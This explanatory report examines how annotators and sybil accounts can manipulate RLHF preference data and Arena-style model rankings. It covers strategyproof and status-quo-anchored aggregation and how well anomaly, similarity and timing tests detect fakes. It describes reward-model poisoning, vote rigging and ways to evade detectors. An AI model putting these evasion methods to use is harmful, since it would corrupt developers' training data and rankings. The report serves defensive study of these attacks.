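An annotator may misreport their preferences to pull the model towards what they actually want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a training method can remove this incentive. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other annotators report.

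Under existing methods, an annotator can gain by lying about their preferences. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the first annotator cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both annotators are honest, A's total benefit is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the method chooses A. But if the first annotator falsely claims to dislike feature 2 as strongly as they like feature 1, A's apparent benefit falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The first annotator's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

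Complete protection against strategic voting can sacrifice most of the achievable benefit. By a classic theorem in voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up providing only 1/k of the best achievable benefit. For example, suppose each of 40 annotators has a favourite answer that is worthless to the other 39, and one further answer pleases everyone almost as much as their favourite. A method that follows one annotator chooses that person's favourite and provides about a fortieth of the benefit of the shared answer.

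Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this cost by accepting a weaker guarantee and making an extra assumption. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best fits one annotator's votes. The method works as follows:

1. It estimates each annotator's weights on a fixed list of features.
2. It draws a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the annotator reported.
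3. It forms every median that the points in these regions could produce, feature by feature.
4. It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median discourages lying because an annotator whose true weight is below it can move it only by reporting a weight above it, which pushes the median further from their true weight. Estimation errors and interactions between features weaken this argument. The extra assumption addresses the interactions by supposing that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently. Language models may not satisfy this because, for example, longer answers also tend to contain more information.

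With d features and n votes per annotator, the most that anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). It also depends on how well the annotator's assigned pairs cover the possible models. The chosen model's shortfall from the best one is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out logarithms, constants and the coverage factor. The developer therefore needs many more annotators than features and a very large number of votes from each. With 384 features and 40 annotators, the second term drops to 0.1 only when each annotator casts about 61 million votes. Such formulas can greatly overstate the real error, but at the scale of a normal annotation project this one guarantees nothing useful.

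### One person with ten accounts

Strategyproofness does not cover sybil attacks, because it is defined for one annotator changing their votes while everyone else's stay fixed. An operator with ten accounts can change ten sets of votes together. The operator may not need to lie, since reporting the same honest opinion ten times can be enough to sway the result.

Random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences, removes the incentive to lie but leaves a strong incentive to register more than once. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that it is strategyproof for language models under similar assumptions about fixed features. Nobody gains by lying, because a participant's report matters only if they are picked, and then they want it to be accurate.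 But someone who joins 99 other people has a 1% chance of being picked with one account and a 9.2% chance with ten.

The same problem affects the median. In a group of 101 honest accounts, the median is the 51st-lowest score. Adding ten sybils that all give top scores moves it to the 56th-lowest, even if no single account could have gained by changing its own report.

Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit by voting under several names. Meir and colleagues describe the research on such rules as consisting mainly of impossibility results. One false-name-proof rule for choosing between two answers follows a unanimous vote and flips a coin if there is any disagreement. Extra accounts don't help an attacker, because a single dissenting vote triggers the coin flip and further votes change nothing. But the rule treats a 99 to 1 split the same as a 50 to 50 split. For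 preference data, where honest annotators often disagree, it would be little more than a series of coin flips.

Robustness to duplicated answers is different from robustness to sybil votes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, concerns datasets that contain several nearly identical answers. Such copies can change a result without any extra voters. Suppose 55 people prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add C, a slightly worse copy of B. The first group ranks the answers A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A. Under a Borda count with two points for first place and one for second, A gets 110 points and B gets 145, so B wins. A developer can reduce this effect by giving similar answers less weight. That would not reduce the influence of sybil accounts, because they vote on the same answers as everyone else.

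### Anchoring the result to the current model

A voting rule can resist sybils better if it favors the status quo. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that any vote should include the status quo as an option. Meir and colleagues' rule adds imaginary votes for it, so that a change needs more than a bare majority of the votes cast.

The rule is meant to meet two conditions. Safety means that sybils cannot force a change against the wishes of the honest majority. Liveness means that honest voters can make a change they all want, even if every sybil opposes it. Suppose everyone votes, sybils have a share e of the votes, and the rule adds imaginary votes equal to a share t.

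For safety, the worst case is that all the sybils support the change. It then passes if the honest votes for it plus e exceed the honest votes against it plus t. If t is at least e, this can happen only when more honest voters support the change than oppose it. For liveness, the worst case is that all the sybils oppose the change and all the honest voters support it. The change passes only if 1 − e is greater than e + t. Setting t equal to e, the smallest safe value, gives

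$$1 - e > 2e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

No other voting rule can do better. Suppose a third of the votes come from sybils and a change gets two thirds of the total. If every honest voter supports the change and every sybil opposes it, liveness requires it to pass. If the sybils and half of the honest voters support it, the honest voters are tied and safety requires keeping the status quo. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the counts must get one of them wrong.

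With 20 sybils among 120 accounts, the rule adds 20 votes for the status quo, so a change needs more than 70 votes from the accounts. Suppose the current model prefers A, as do 60 of the 100 honest annotators. The sybils can raise B's total only from 40 to 60, so A stays. If the current model prefers B instead, A's 60 honest votes also fall short. The rule prevents sybils from imposing a change that the honest majority rejects, but it also blocks some changes that that majority wants.

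The same method works for scores. If the developer adds imaginary accounts that all report the current model's score and then takes the median, the result always lies between the current score and the honest median. An ordinary median, by contrast, can overshoot the honest median. The one-third limit still applies.

Low participation makes the limit stricter. If m is the share of all accounts that belong to honest people who don't vote, both conditions can hold only when 3e + 2m < 1. With 10% sybils, fewer than 35% of accounts can be honest non-voters. This assumes the worst case, that all the non-voters prefer the status quo. If they have the same opinions as the honest people who vote, the condition is 3e + m < 1, which means that sybils must make up less than a third of the accounts that vote. That assumption fits a paid platform that assigns pairs at random fairly well, but it may not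 fit a public site, where people with strong opinions may vote more often.

These theorems concern votes on proposals and positions on a line, so applying them to RLHF takes some interpretation. The natural status quo is the current model, and the penalty on drifting from the starting model already favours it in a similar way. But a developer training a model for the first time may have no status quo worth protecting. Shapiro and Talmon also let the status quo change with each decision. If sybils succeed in one collection phase, the next phase starts from a model they influenced, and the imaginary votes make their changes harder to undo.

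## Can anomaly scores tell fake annotators from people who disagree?

Robust aggregation fails once sybils hold too large a share of the accounts, so a developer has good reason to find and remove fakes before aggregating votes. Anomaly scores can find crude fakes, such as accounts that click at random or repeat the same vote. They do much worse against an operator whose accounts vote honestly most of the time, because the few dishonest votes look like ordinary disagreement. Most of the evidence comes from simulations on Arena's public model rankings. One study tested detection on reward-model data, and none of the experiments used accounts that one party was known to control.

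### Questions with known answers

The simplest check uses gold questions, which are comparisons where the developer already knows the better answer. The developer mixes them into the normal work and counts how many each annotator gets right.

Suppose every annotator answers 20 gold questions and needs 13 right to pass. Someone who clicks at random passes 13% of the time. The share of honest annotators who fail depends on how clear the questions are. If they get 90% right on average, fewer than one in 1,000 fails, but if they get 75% right, one in ten fails.

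A figure of 75% is realistic for ordinary preference data. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) drew random samples of votes from the site and had graduate students judge the same answers after checking the facts. The site's visitors agreed with the students on 73% to 83% of comparisons. A developer who wants few false positives therefore has to pick unusually clear questions, such as a pair in which one answer contains a wrong sum.

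An operator who wants to promote a company or weaken a safety rule has no reason to fail gold questions, which have known answers. Their accounts can answer all of these correctly and vote dishonestly only on matters of taste. An operator with many accounts also sees more of the gold questions than anyone else and may learn to recognise the ones that recur.

Gold questions are still useful against carelessness, which can do damage even without an attacker. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of a sample of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking.

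### Agreement with other annotators

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can compare annotators with each other. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, using medical assessments as their example. It estimates the right answers and the annotators' reliability together. A simple version for pairs of answers works like this:

1. Treat the majority's choice on each pair as the right answer for now.
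2. Estimate each annotator's reliability a, the share of pairs on which they made that choice.
3. Recount the votes on each pair, giving each annotator's vote a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets zero. This weighting handles careless annotators well.

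Sybils can defeat this method because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose three honest annotators and two sybils judge every pair. Each honest annotator is right 75% of the time. The sybils always vote together for the answer that suits their operator, which is right half the time. They win the majority whenever at least one honest annotator agrees with them. In the first round, the sybils match the majority on 78% of pairs and each honest annotator matches it on 72%, so the method rates the sybils as more reliable. Reweighting the votes changes no results, and the final answers are right on 70% of pairs. A simple majority of the three honest annotators would have been right on 84%.

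The method also needs several judgements on each pair, whereas most of the comparisons in InstructGPT's data had only one.

A more basic difficulty is that honest people may not agree much. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates with a keen interest in language research, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged model answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, multiplied by 100 so that 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Across the five criteria and four pairs of models, the highest of the 20 values was 27, and five were below zero.

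This was a small study of deliberately subjective questions, and other annotators have agreed more. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which is roughly 45 on the same scale if each answer was equally likely to win. High agreement can also be misleading. In Chiang and colleagues' sample, two graduate students agreed on 79% of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. One preferred GPT-4-Turbo 82.5% of the time and the other 89.4%. Leaving ties aside, they would have agreed on about 76% of comparisons if they had picked it at random at those rates.

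Low agreement with other annotators is poor evidence of bad faith, and a developer who removes annotators for it will lose some sincere people with unusual tastes. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the overall ranking of models that each user's votes imply, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This could expose someone who votes at random, but it would need many votes from each user and would probably miss an operator who ranks every model normally except one.

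### Comparing an account with normal voting

A likelihood test bases the anomaly score on a model of how ordinary annotators vote. Arena suits this kind of test because it has many past votes on the same pairs of models.

Chiang and colleagues give each new vote a p-value. This is roughly the share of past votes on the same two models that favoured the second model at least as strongly as the new vote does. After j votes, the account's score is

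$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

The test flags the account if this score exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. It checks at five random points within the first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks.

Suppose 80% of past voters preferred the first model. A vote for the second has a p-value of about 0.2 and adds 3.2 to an account's score, while a vote for the first adds nothing. After 20 votes on pairs like this, the threshold is about 60 at the stricter of the two settings the researchers tried, so the test would flag the account only if it had sided with the minority at least 19 times.

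The researchers tried the test on 25 users whose prompts were plainly abnormal, such as someone who typed "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users (52%) and one normal user. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, which is close to the share of flags that were correct (13 of 14), not the share of abnormal users caught. The abnormal users it missed behaved abnormally only part of the time, as a careful sybil account would.

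Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers on tests against deliberate manipulation. They first simulated attacks on 1.67 million Arena votes. The simulated attacker recognised a target model by its answers with 95% accuracy. It voted for or against the model when it recognised it, and abstained otherwise.

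| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker had to submit many more prompts than votes because the site decides which models appear, but 3,127 votes are only 0.2% of the dataset. According to the paper's summary, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight one-place moves among the top five models took more. Arena told the researchers that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

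The researchers then considered two situations for the defender. In one, the defender knows how ordinary users vote but not how an attacker would. For an account with votes x₁ to xₙ, the test statistic is

$$T(x) = -2 \ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid \text{ordinary user})$$

To test an account, the defender simulates many ordinary accounts with the same number of votes, and flags the real account if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a T at least as large. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but attackers who used the public ranking to vote normally in those cases easily avoided detection.

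In the other situation, the defender also knows how the attacker will vote, having supplied the attacker with false information. The site adds random noise to the ratings it publishes and keeps the true ones private. An attacker who imitates the published ratings then votes a little differently from real users. The defender measures the difference with the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{attacker})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{ordinary user})}$$

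The Bradley-Terry model gives both probabilities, using the published ratings for the attacker and the true ratings for ordinary users. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that no other test between two known alternatives catches more attackers at the same false positive rate.

For example, suppose real users prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but the published ratings imply 40%. Each vote for B multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each vote for A divides it by 1.5. An attacker who follows the published ratings would need about 57 votes on such pairs, on average, to bring the ratio to 100 to 1. Huang and colleagues found that more noise improved detection but made the published ranking less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish a ranking.

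Developers who train reward models usually keep anomaly scores private, so nobody could be misled this way. An attacker also wouldn't need the scores to imitate an honest annotator, because they could vote sincerely on every pair that didn't matter to them.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker may not need to vote on the target model. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can shift the target's rank. The researchers simulated two attacks that exploit this, as well as simpler ones that used only votes on the target, and tested three defences.

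- **Suspending accounts that keep casting the same vote.** This removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack that abstained whenever the target was absent, even when suspension required 100 identical votes in a row. An attacker who varies their votes avoids it.
- **A likelihood test like that of Huang and colleagues.** It detected random voting and one of the two indirect attacks. When about 20% of the attacker's votes were normal ones, the detection rate for that attack fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The other indirect attack was hard to detect without any such change.
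- **Discarding votes against a strong favourite.** As this filter became stricter, the gains from the two indirect attacks fell from 10 and 9 places to 6 and 7.

In its strictest form, the last filter discarded any vote against a model with an expected win rate above 70%. This distorts the ranking even when nobody attacks, because if 75% of honest voters prefer A to B, the filter throws out the other 25% and leaves a unanimous result.

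### Short histories and changing standards

Testing an account's behaviour requires a long record of votes, and the number of votes per annotator varies widely. The averages below are calculated from the sizes of three datasets, as reported by Chiang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Conversations | Annotators | Average per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 338,704 | 143 | 2,369 |
| OpenAssistant, written and rated by volunteers | 66,497 | 13,500 | 5 |
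| Arena, to January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 3 |

Users in the larger Arena dataset that Huang and colleagues used cast an average of 3.5 votes each. At that rate, the 3,127 votes that moved a model from fifth place to first would come from about 900 accounts, none with enough votes for a useful test.

Small paid workforces provide a much longer voting history for each annotator, which should make detection easier. But they usually judge pairs of answers that nobody has voted on before, so the developer has to judge what counts as a normal vote from a reward model's predictions. InstructGPT's honest annotators disagreed with such predictions about three times in ten.

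A small workforce also gives each fake account a larger share of the votes. Wu and colleagues point to a publicly available safety dataset with 70 annotators, where four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of the data. They recommend spreading the work over many more people, but that would leave the developer with less evidence about each account.

Normal voting can change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how Arena's visitors judge models over time, argues that people's standards have risen. It also notes that visitors can vote that both answers are bad. If new visitors do this more often than earlier ones did, a test based on old votes could mistake their higher standards for abnormal behaviour.

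### Arena's defences in 2026

Zhao and colleagues report that in late 2024, besides testing individual users, Arena used bot detection by Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA, limited daily votes from each IP address, filtered out low-quality data, and removed heavily repeated prompts. In October 2024, they still got an automated program past the bot checks. It submitted 100 prompts and voted for a tie each time to avoid affecting the ranking. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that Arena was also adding reCAPTCHA and logins.

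Arena's current policies do not reveal which of these defences remain. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* is now marked as out of date. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) covers which models the site lists, how it selects them for comparison and what data it shares. It does not mention bot checks, logins, vote limits or tests for abnormal users. Neither does Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version online in October 2026. The defences may still be in force, since a site has good reason not to tell attackers what it checks, but outsiders can't confirm this or tell how well any current test works.

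### Comparing accounts with one another

Sybil accounts share a purpose, so they may resemble each other more than honest accounts do. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, therefore gives less weight to participants whose updates keep pushing the model in the same direction, on the assumption that honest participants' updates will vary more.

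A developer could count how often two accounts agree on the preference comparisons both have judged, but on a large platform many pairs would match by chance. Suppose that any two honest annotators agree on 72.6% of comparisons, as InstructGPT's did, and that each comparison is independent. Two annotators who have judged the same 20 comparisons would then agree on all of them with a probability of about 0.17%. Forty contractors form 780 pairs, so the developer should expect about one perfect match by chance. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so the expected number rises to about 83,000. On the larger platform, each pair would need 56 comparisons in common before the expected number of chance matches fell below one. Honest people with similar tastes would add further matches.

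Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a preprint about combining reports from AI agents, proves that reports alone can't always reveal whether they share a source. Take a statement that is equally likely to be true or false, and two reports that it is true. Each report is right with probability p. If the second is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the statement is true with probability p. If the reports are independent, the probability is

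$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

With p at 0.7, the right conclusion is 70% in the first case and 84.5% in the second. Anyone who sees only the two reports has the same information in both cases and must give the same estimate. In at least one case, the estimate will be wrong by half the gap or more, which is 7.2 percentage points here. The general minimum is

$$\delta(p) = \frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2\,[\,p^2 + (1-p)^2\,]}$$

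This holds even though the person combining the reports knows exactly how reliable each one is.

The theorem concerns a single pair of reports, so similarity can still be useful over a longer history, which contains more information. Two independent reporters who are each right 70% of the time agree on only 58% of statements, so they would agree on 20 in a row about twice in 100,000 attempts, while exact copies would always agree. Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of a common source but shows that it can't be a reliable test in every case. With preference data, the uncertainty persists even over long histories, because independent people may hold the same opinions and an operator can make accounts differ.

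Bara's reports are also evidence about a fact, so a second report from the same source deserves less weight. The same reasoning does not apply to preferences, because a developer wants to count every honest person, even those who formed their opinions from the same newspaper.

Bara also tested a program that groups reports by how similar their text is. A small language model read invented company memos and estimated each company's revenue. Each of the 200 test cases had four reports, based on either one memo or four different memos. Bara replaced the model's written reasoning with standard text in similar or dissimilar wording, leaving the estimates unchanged. Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.43, while changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by only 0.04. The program grouped together 62% of pairs from different memos when their wording was similar,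 and separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when their wording was dissimilar.

The experiment covers one language model, one kind of task and one way of measuring similarity. The replacement text also contained no information about which memo a report came from, so a program that looked only at the text could not identify the memo. Bara calls this a deliberately artificial stress test. It shows that wording can mislead such a program, but it does not give an error rate for comparing annotators' voting histories.

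### Comparing single votes with the reward model

Without reliable account labels, a developer can only examine votes one by one. One common score is the loss, which measures how badly the trained reward model fits a vote. Another is influence, which estimates how much the model's results on a trusted set of comparisons would change if the developer removed the vote and retrained the model. Influence comes closer to measuring harm, but it requires trusted comparisons and can also be high for honest votes.

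Wu and colleagues tested three defences on a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. They reversed 0.3% of the votes in a dataset about harmful answers, choosing comparisons that resembled the answer they wanted to promote or demote.

The loss defence trained the model once, removed the votes with the highest loss and trained it again. It removed 1.5 times as many votes as the attacker had reversed, but a real developer would not know how many votes had been reversed. A spectral defence looked for outliers in the numerical representations of the text, much as filter algorithms in robust statistics do. The third defence, ALIBI, used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single data point can have much effect on the model.

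None of the three made a significant difference, and the attack still succeeded nearly every time. ALIBI did better on product recommendations. With 10% of the votes reversed, it reduced the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a product, and to about 40% for attacks that demoted one. It also helped in two of three tests with simulated robots.

The loss defence may have failed on the safety dataset because the data is repetitive. Wu and colleagues note that many of its comparisons contain the same or similar answers, so an attacker can reverse a whole cluster of related votes. Any honest votes left in the cluster then probably look like the errors, as they can under R3M.

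Ordinary disagreement would hide reversed votes even without such clusters. Suppose 30,000 honest votes in a large dataset contradict the reward model, and an attacker adds 300 that look just like them. A developer who removed 450 of these 30,300 votes would catch only four or five of the attacker's on average.

### How many flags are right?

When sybils are rare, even an accurate test flags mostly honest people. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are sybils, and a test catches 90% of the sybils but wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators. It flags 90 sybils and 495 honest people, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are sybils.

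In general, if s is the sybil share, c the share of sybils that the test catches and f the share of honest annotators that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,c}{s\,c + (1-s)\,f}$$

With the same test, the result depends heavily on how common sybils are.

| Sybil share of accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
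| 17% (20 of 120) | 78% |

Flags are right more often in trials with equal numbers of normal and abnormal users than they would be where abnormal users are rare. In Chiang and colleagues' trial, 93% of the flags were right. If only 1% of users had been abnormal, 12% of the flags would have been right at the same error rates. That estimate is uncertain because the trial's 4% false positive rate comes from one flagged user among 25 normal users. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 20%.

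Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the developer does with the flags. Deleting all 585 accounts would cut the sybil share from 1% to about 0.1%, but it would also remove 495 honest annotators, or 5% of them. If those 495 were a random sample, losing them would hardly change the reward model. But an anomaly score picks out people whose votes are unusual. If 495 of the 9,900 honest annotators shared a religious or political outlook that affected their votes, the test could, in the worst case, flag exactly those people. The false positive rate would still be 5%, but the reward model would be trained without any votes from that group.

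## What does timing across collection phases add?

Anomaly scores depend on how an account votes. Sign-up and voting times are separate evidence that a developer can use even when every vote looks ordinary. On social networks, timing has exposed very large groups of fake and hijacked accounts, mostly because their operators worked fast. It is much weaker against small groups and patient operators. The studies cover Facebook, Instagram, review sites and votes in cryptocurrency groups, and none tested timing on RLHF data with known sybil accounts.

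### Collection in rounds

Developers often gather votes in phases, such as the weekly batches of a vendor contract. If they retrain the reward model and the language model between phases, the updated language model writes the answers that annotators judge next. An operator of fake accounts who wants to influence that model has to vote before the phase closes, which can concentrate sybil votes in a short period. Retraining also makes the effects of fake votes harder to undo if they are discovered late. A developer who finds fake accounts in March can delete their January votes, but the answers annotators judged in February came from a model trained on those votes.

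To use timing, the developer needs each account's label and sign-up time, the time of every vote, and the version of the model that wrote the answers.

### Bursts of new accounts or votes

Review spammers start posting as soon as someone hires them, according to *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020), so their reviews tend to arrive in bursts. *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals* (2016) describes an earlier method that looks for periods in which the number of reviews, the average rating and the share of reviewers who have posted only once all change together. A developer could similarly track the number of votes, the share from new accounts, and how often one kind of answer wins.

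Researchers struggle to test such methods because people can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones. Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms*, avoided this problem by buying fake likes. They created 13 empty Facebook pages whose description asked people not to like them. They paid four "like farms" for likes on eight of the pages and advertised the other five through Facebook. They assumed that every account a farm sent was either fake or hijacked.

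Three of the farms delivered in bursts, and one of them sent likes from more than 700 accounts within four hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, delivered 621 likes steadily over about two weeks, much as the Facebook advertisements did. A month later, Facebook had closed only one of the BoostLikes accounts, compared with 9 to 44 from each of the other farms. BoostLikes charged $190 for a thousand American likes, about two to three times the $60 to $95 that the others charged.

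A small group of sybils can also hide by spreading its sign-ups over several days. Suppose a platform gets 40 sign-ups a day, with random variation of about six. Twenty sybils who join on one day stand out. If they join over ten days, they add 20 to an expected total of 400, which already varies by about 20.

### Accounts that act together

Several systems look for accounts that do the same things at the same times. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes one that Facebook used against fake likes. The system flags any group of at least n accounts that all liked the same m pages, with the likes for each page falling within one short time window. The windows for different pages can be months apart, so pausing between pages doesn't help an operator evade detection.

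This rule limits how fast a group can act. Beutel and colleagues give an example with n = 20, m = 5 and a window of one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose an operator with N accounts promotes M pages in turn, each time using as many accounts as the rule allows. The number of likes the operator can place at once is

$$(m-1)N + (n-1)M - (n-1)(m-1)$$

With 1,000 accounts and 100 pages, this is 5,824 likes instead of 100,000. After that, each page can gain only about three likes a day. A different schedule might allow more, but finding the best one is an unsolved mathematical problem.

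Facebook's SynchroTrap, the subject of Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, also covers actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an internet address, and happen within a set time, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is

$$\frac{\text{matched actions}}{\text{actions of the first} + \text{actions of the second} - \text{matched actions}}$$

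If two accounts each take 50 actions and 40 of them match, their similarity is 40/60, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a possible campaign. In one month of 2013, it found 1,156 campaigns involving over two million accounts.

Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of these accounts and judged at least 99% of them malicious. They also checked 22 groups that CopyCatch had flagged and found deception behind all of them. The flags were nearly always right, but these checks didn't measure how many fake accounts the systems missed. To test that, Beutel and colleagues planted attacks in artificial data. A single run found nearly all the accounts in large attacks but had trouble with the smallest, which used 50 accounts on 25 pages.

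Many of the accounts CopyCatch flagged belonged to real people. Only five of its 22 groups consisted of fake accounts, while 13 came from malicious browser extensions that acted without the owners' consent. If an annotator's account were hijacked this way, the developer would want to delete only the votes cast after the hijacking.

Li, Fei and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, come closest to measuring what timing adds. They compared two ways of linking accounts in 2.8 million restaurant reviews from the Chinese site Dianping. One linked accounts that had reviewed the same restaurants. The other required both accounts to be in a burst of activity and to review the same restaurant within three days of each other. They then grouped the linked accounts and measured purity, the share of accounts that belong to the majority type in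 their group (spammers or ordinary users). Purity was 69% to 72% without timing and 83% to 88% with it.

Dianping's own filter labelled which accounts were spammers. It combined over 100 algorithms, and the company's technology chief claimed it was about 95% accurate. If some of those algorithms use timing, the comparison favours the method that also uses timing.

Of these studies, DuPont's *New Online Communities* (2024) most obviously resembles work on preference data, but it has the weakest labels. DuPont searched for sybils in about 7.2 million votes cast by members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that usually manage shared cryptocurrency. A neural network summarised each voter's record, including when they voted, and a clustering program grouped voters with similar summaries. In a sample of 300,000 votes, this method identified 9,947 suspected sybils,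 about 14% of the voters without a registered name.

Nobody knew which of these voters were fake. DuPont defined sybils as clusters of similar anonymous voters, which would include honest people who vote alike. DuPont also planted one artificial sybil as a test. Timing was only one of several inputs, so the results can't show how much it contributed. DuPont reports that merging the suspects shrank the voting network by 3.7%, but the published counts fall from 89,833 to 87,874, which is 2.2%. The results show that clusters of similar voters exist, which is a much weaker finding than DuPont's claim to identify sybils effectively.

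### Why synchrony is harder to use on annotators

At Facebook, SynchroTrap discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts because almost all the accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious. That cutoff would not work for a workforce as small as InstructGPT's, where two accounts could cast 5% of the votes.

These systems also need several accounts to act on the same object. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one judge, so two accounts run by the same person might never vote on the same pair. A developer could match accounts on something broader, such as an internet address or the model they vote for, but then more of the honest annotators would match too. For example, contractors who share an office connection and work the same shift would look almost perfectly synchronised.

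An operator can avoid detection by giving each account a different schedule. Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap still limits an attacker with unlimited accounts, because there are only so many schedules that don't overlap too much. If the detection period contains w time windows, their upper limit on the number of accounts acting on one object is

$$\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2 \rfloor}$$

For seven one-day windows, the limit is 35 accounts. With the one-hour windows in their example, a week has 168 windows and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹, so it offers no practical protection. Their economic argument is more convincing. Operators rent machines by the hour and have customers with deadlines, so spreading the work out costs money. The BoostLikes price fits this explanation. Someone who wants to influence a model for their own reasons may have no customer, but the end of a collection phase still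 sets a deadline.

### Accounts that change after a clean start

Some operators build up an account's reputation before misusing it. On Dianping, these "raised" accounts made up over 40% of the spammers, and businesses paid four times as much for their reviews. Li and colleagues detected 85% of them using only the times of their reviews. They modeled each account as switching between an active state, with short gaps between reviews, and an inactive state, with long gaps. They estimated typical gaps and switching patterns separately for spammers and ordinary users, then classified each account by which set fit it better. Paid annotators vote when tasks are available, so the gaps between their votes may reveal less about their motives.

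A developer can instead watch for a change in an account's votes. Suppose an account agrees with the reward model on 70% of comparisons at first, about the rate for InstructGPT's honest annotators, and then drops to 50% when it starts voting on its operator's behalf. A likelihood test on the whole history could miss this, because after 500 votes at 70% and 50 votes at 50%, the overall rate is still 68%.

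A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, gives more weight to recent votes. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and never falls below it:

$$S_j = \max(0,\; S_{j-1} + z_j), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} \ln(0.5/0.3) \approx +0.51 & \text{if vote } j \text{ disagrees} \\ \ln(0.5/0.7) \approx -0.34 & \text{if vote } j \text{ agrees} \end{cases}$$

Each step is the logarithm of the vote's probability at 50% agreement divided by its probability at 70%. While the account votes honestly, the average step is −0.08 and the score keeps returning to zero. After the change, the average step is +0.087. If the alarm threshold is 4, the score should reach it after about 46 votes (4/0.087). The true average is nearer 40, because the score can't fall below zero.

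At this threshold, an honest annotator with a steady 70% rate would trigger a false alarm roughly once every 900 votes. HH-RLHF's annotators averaged 2,369 conversations each, so at one vote per conversation, a typical honest annotator would trigger two or three false alarms. A threshold of 8 would reduce false alarms to about one in 50,000 votes, but detection would take about 86 votes.

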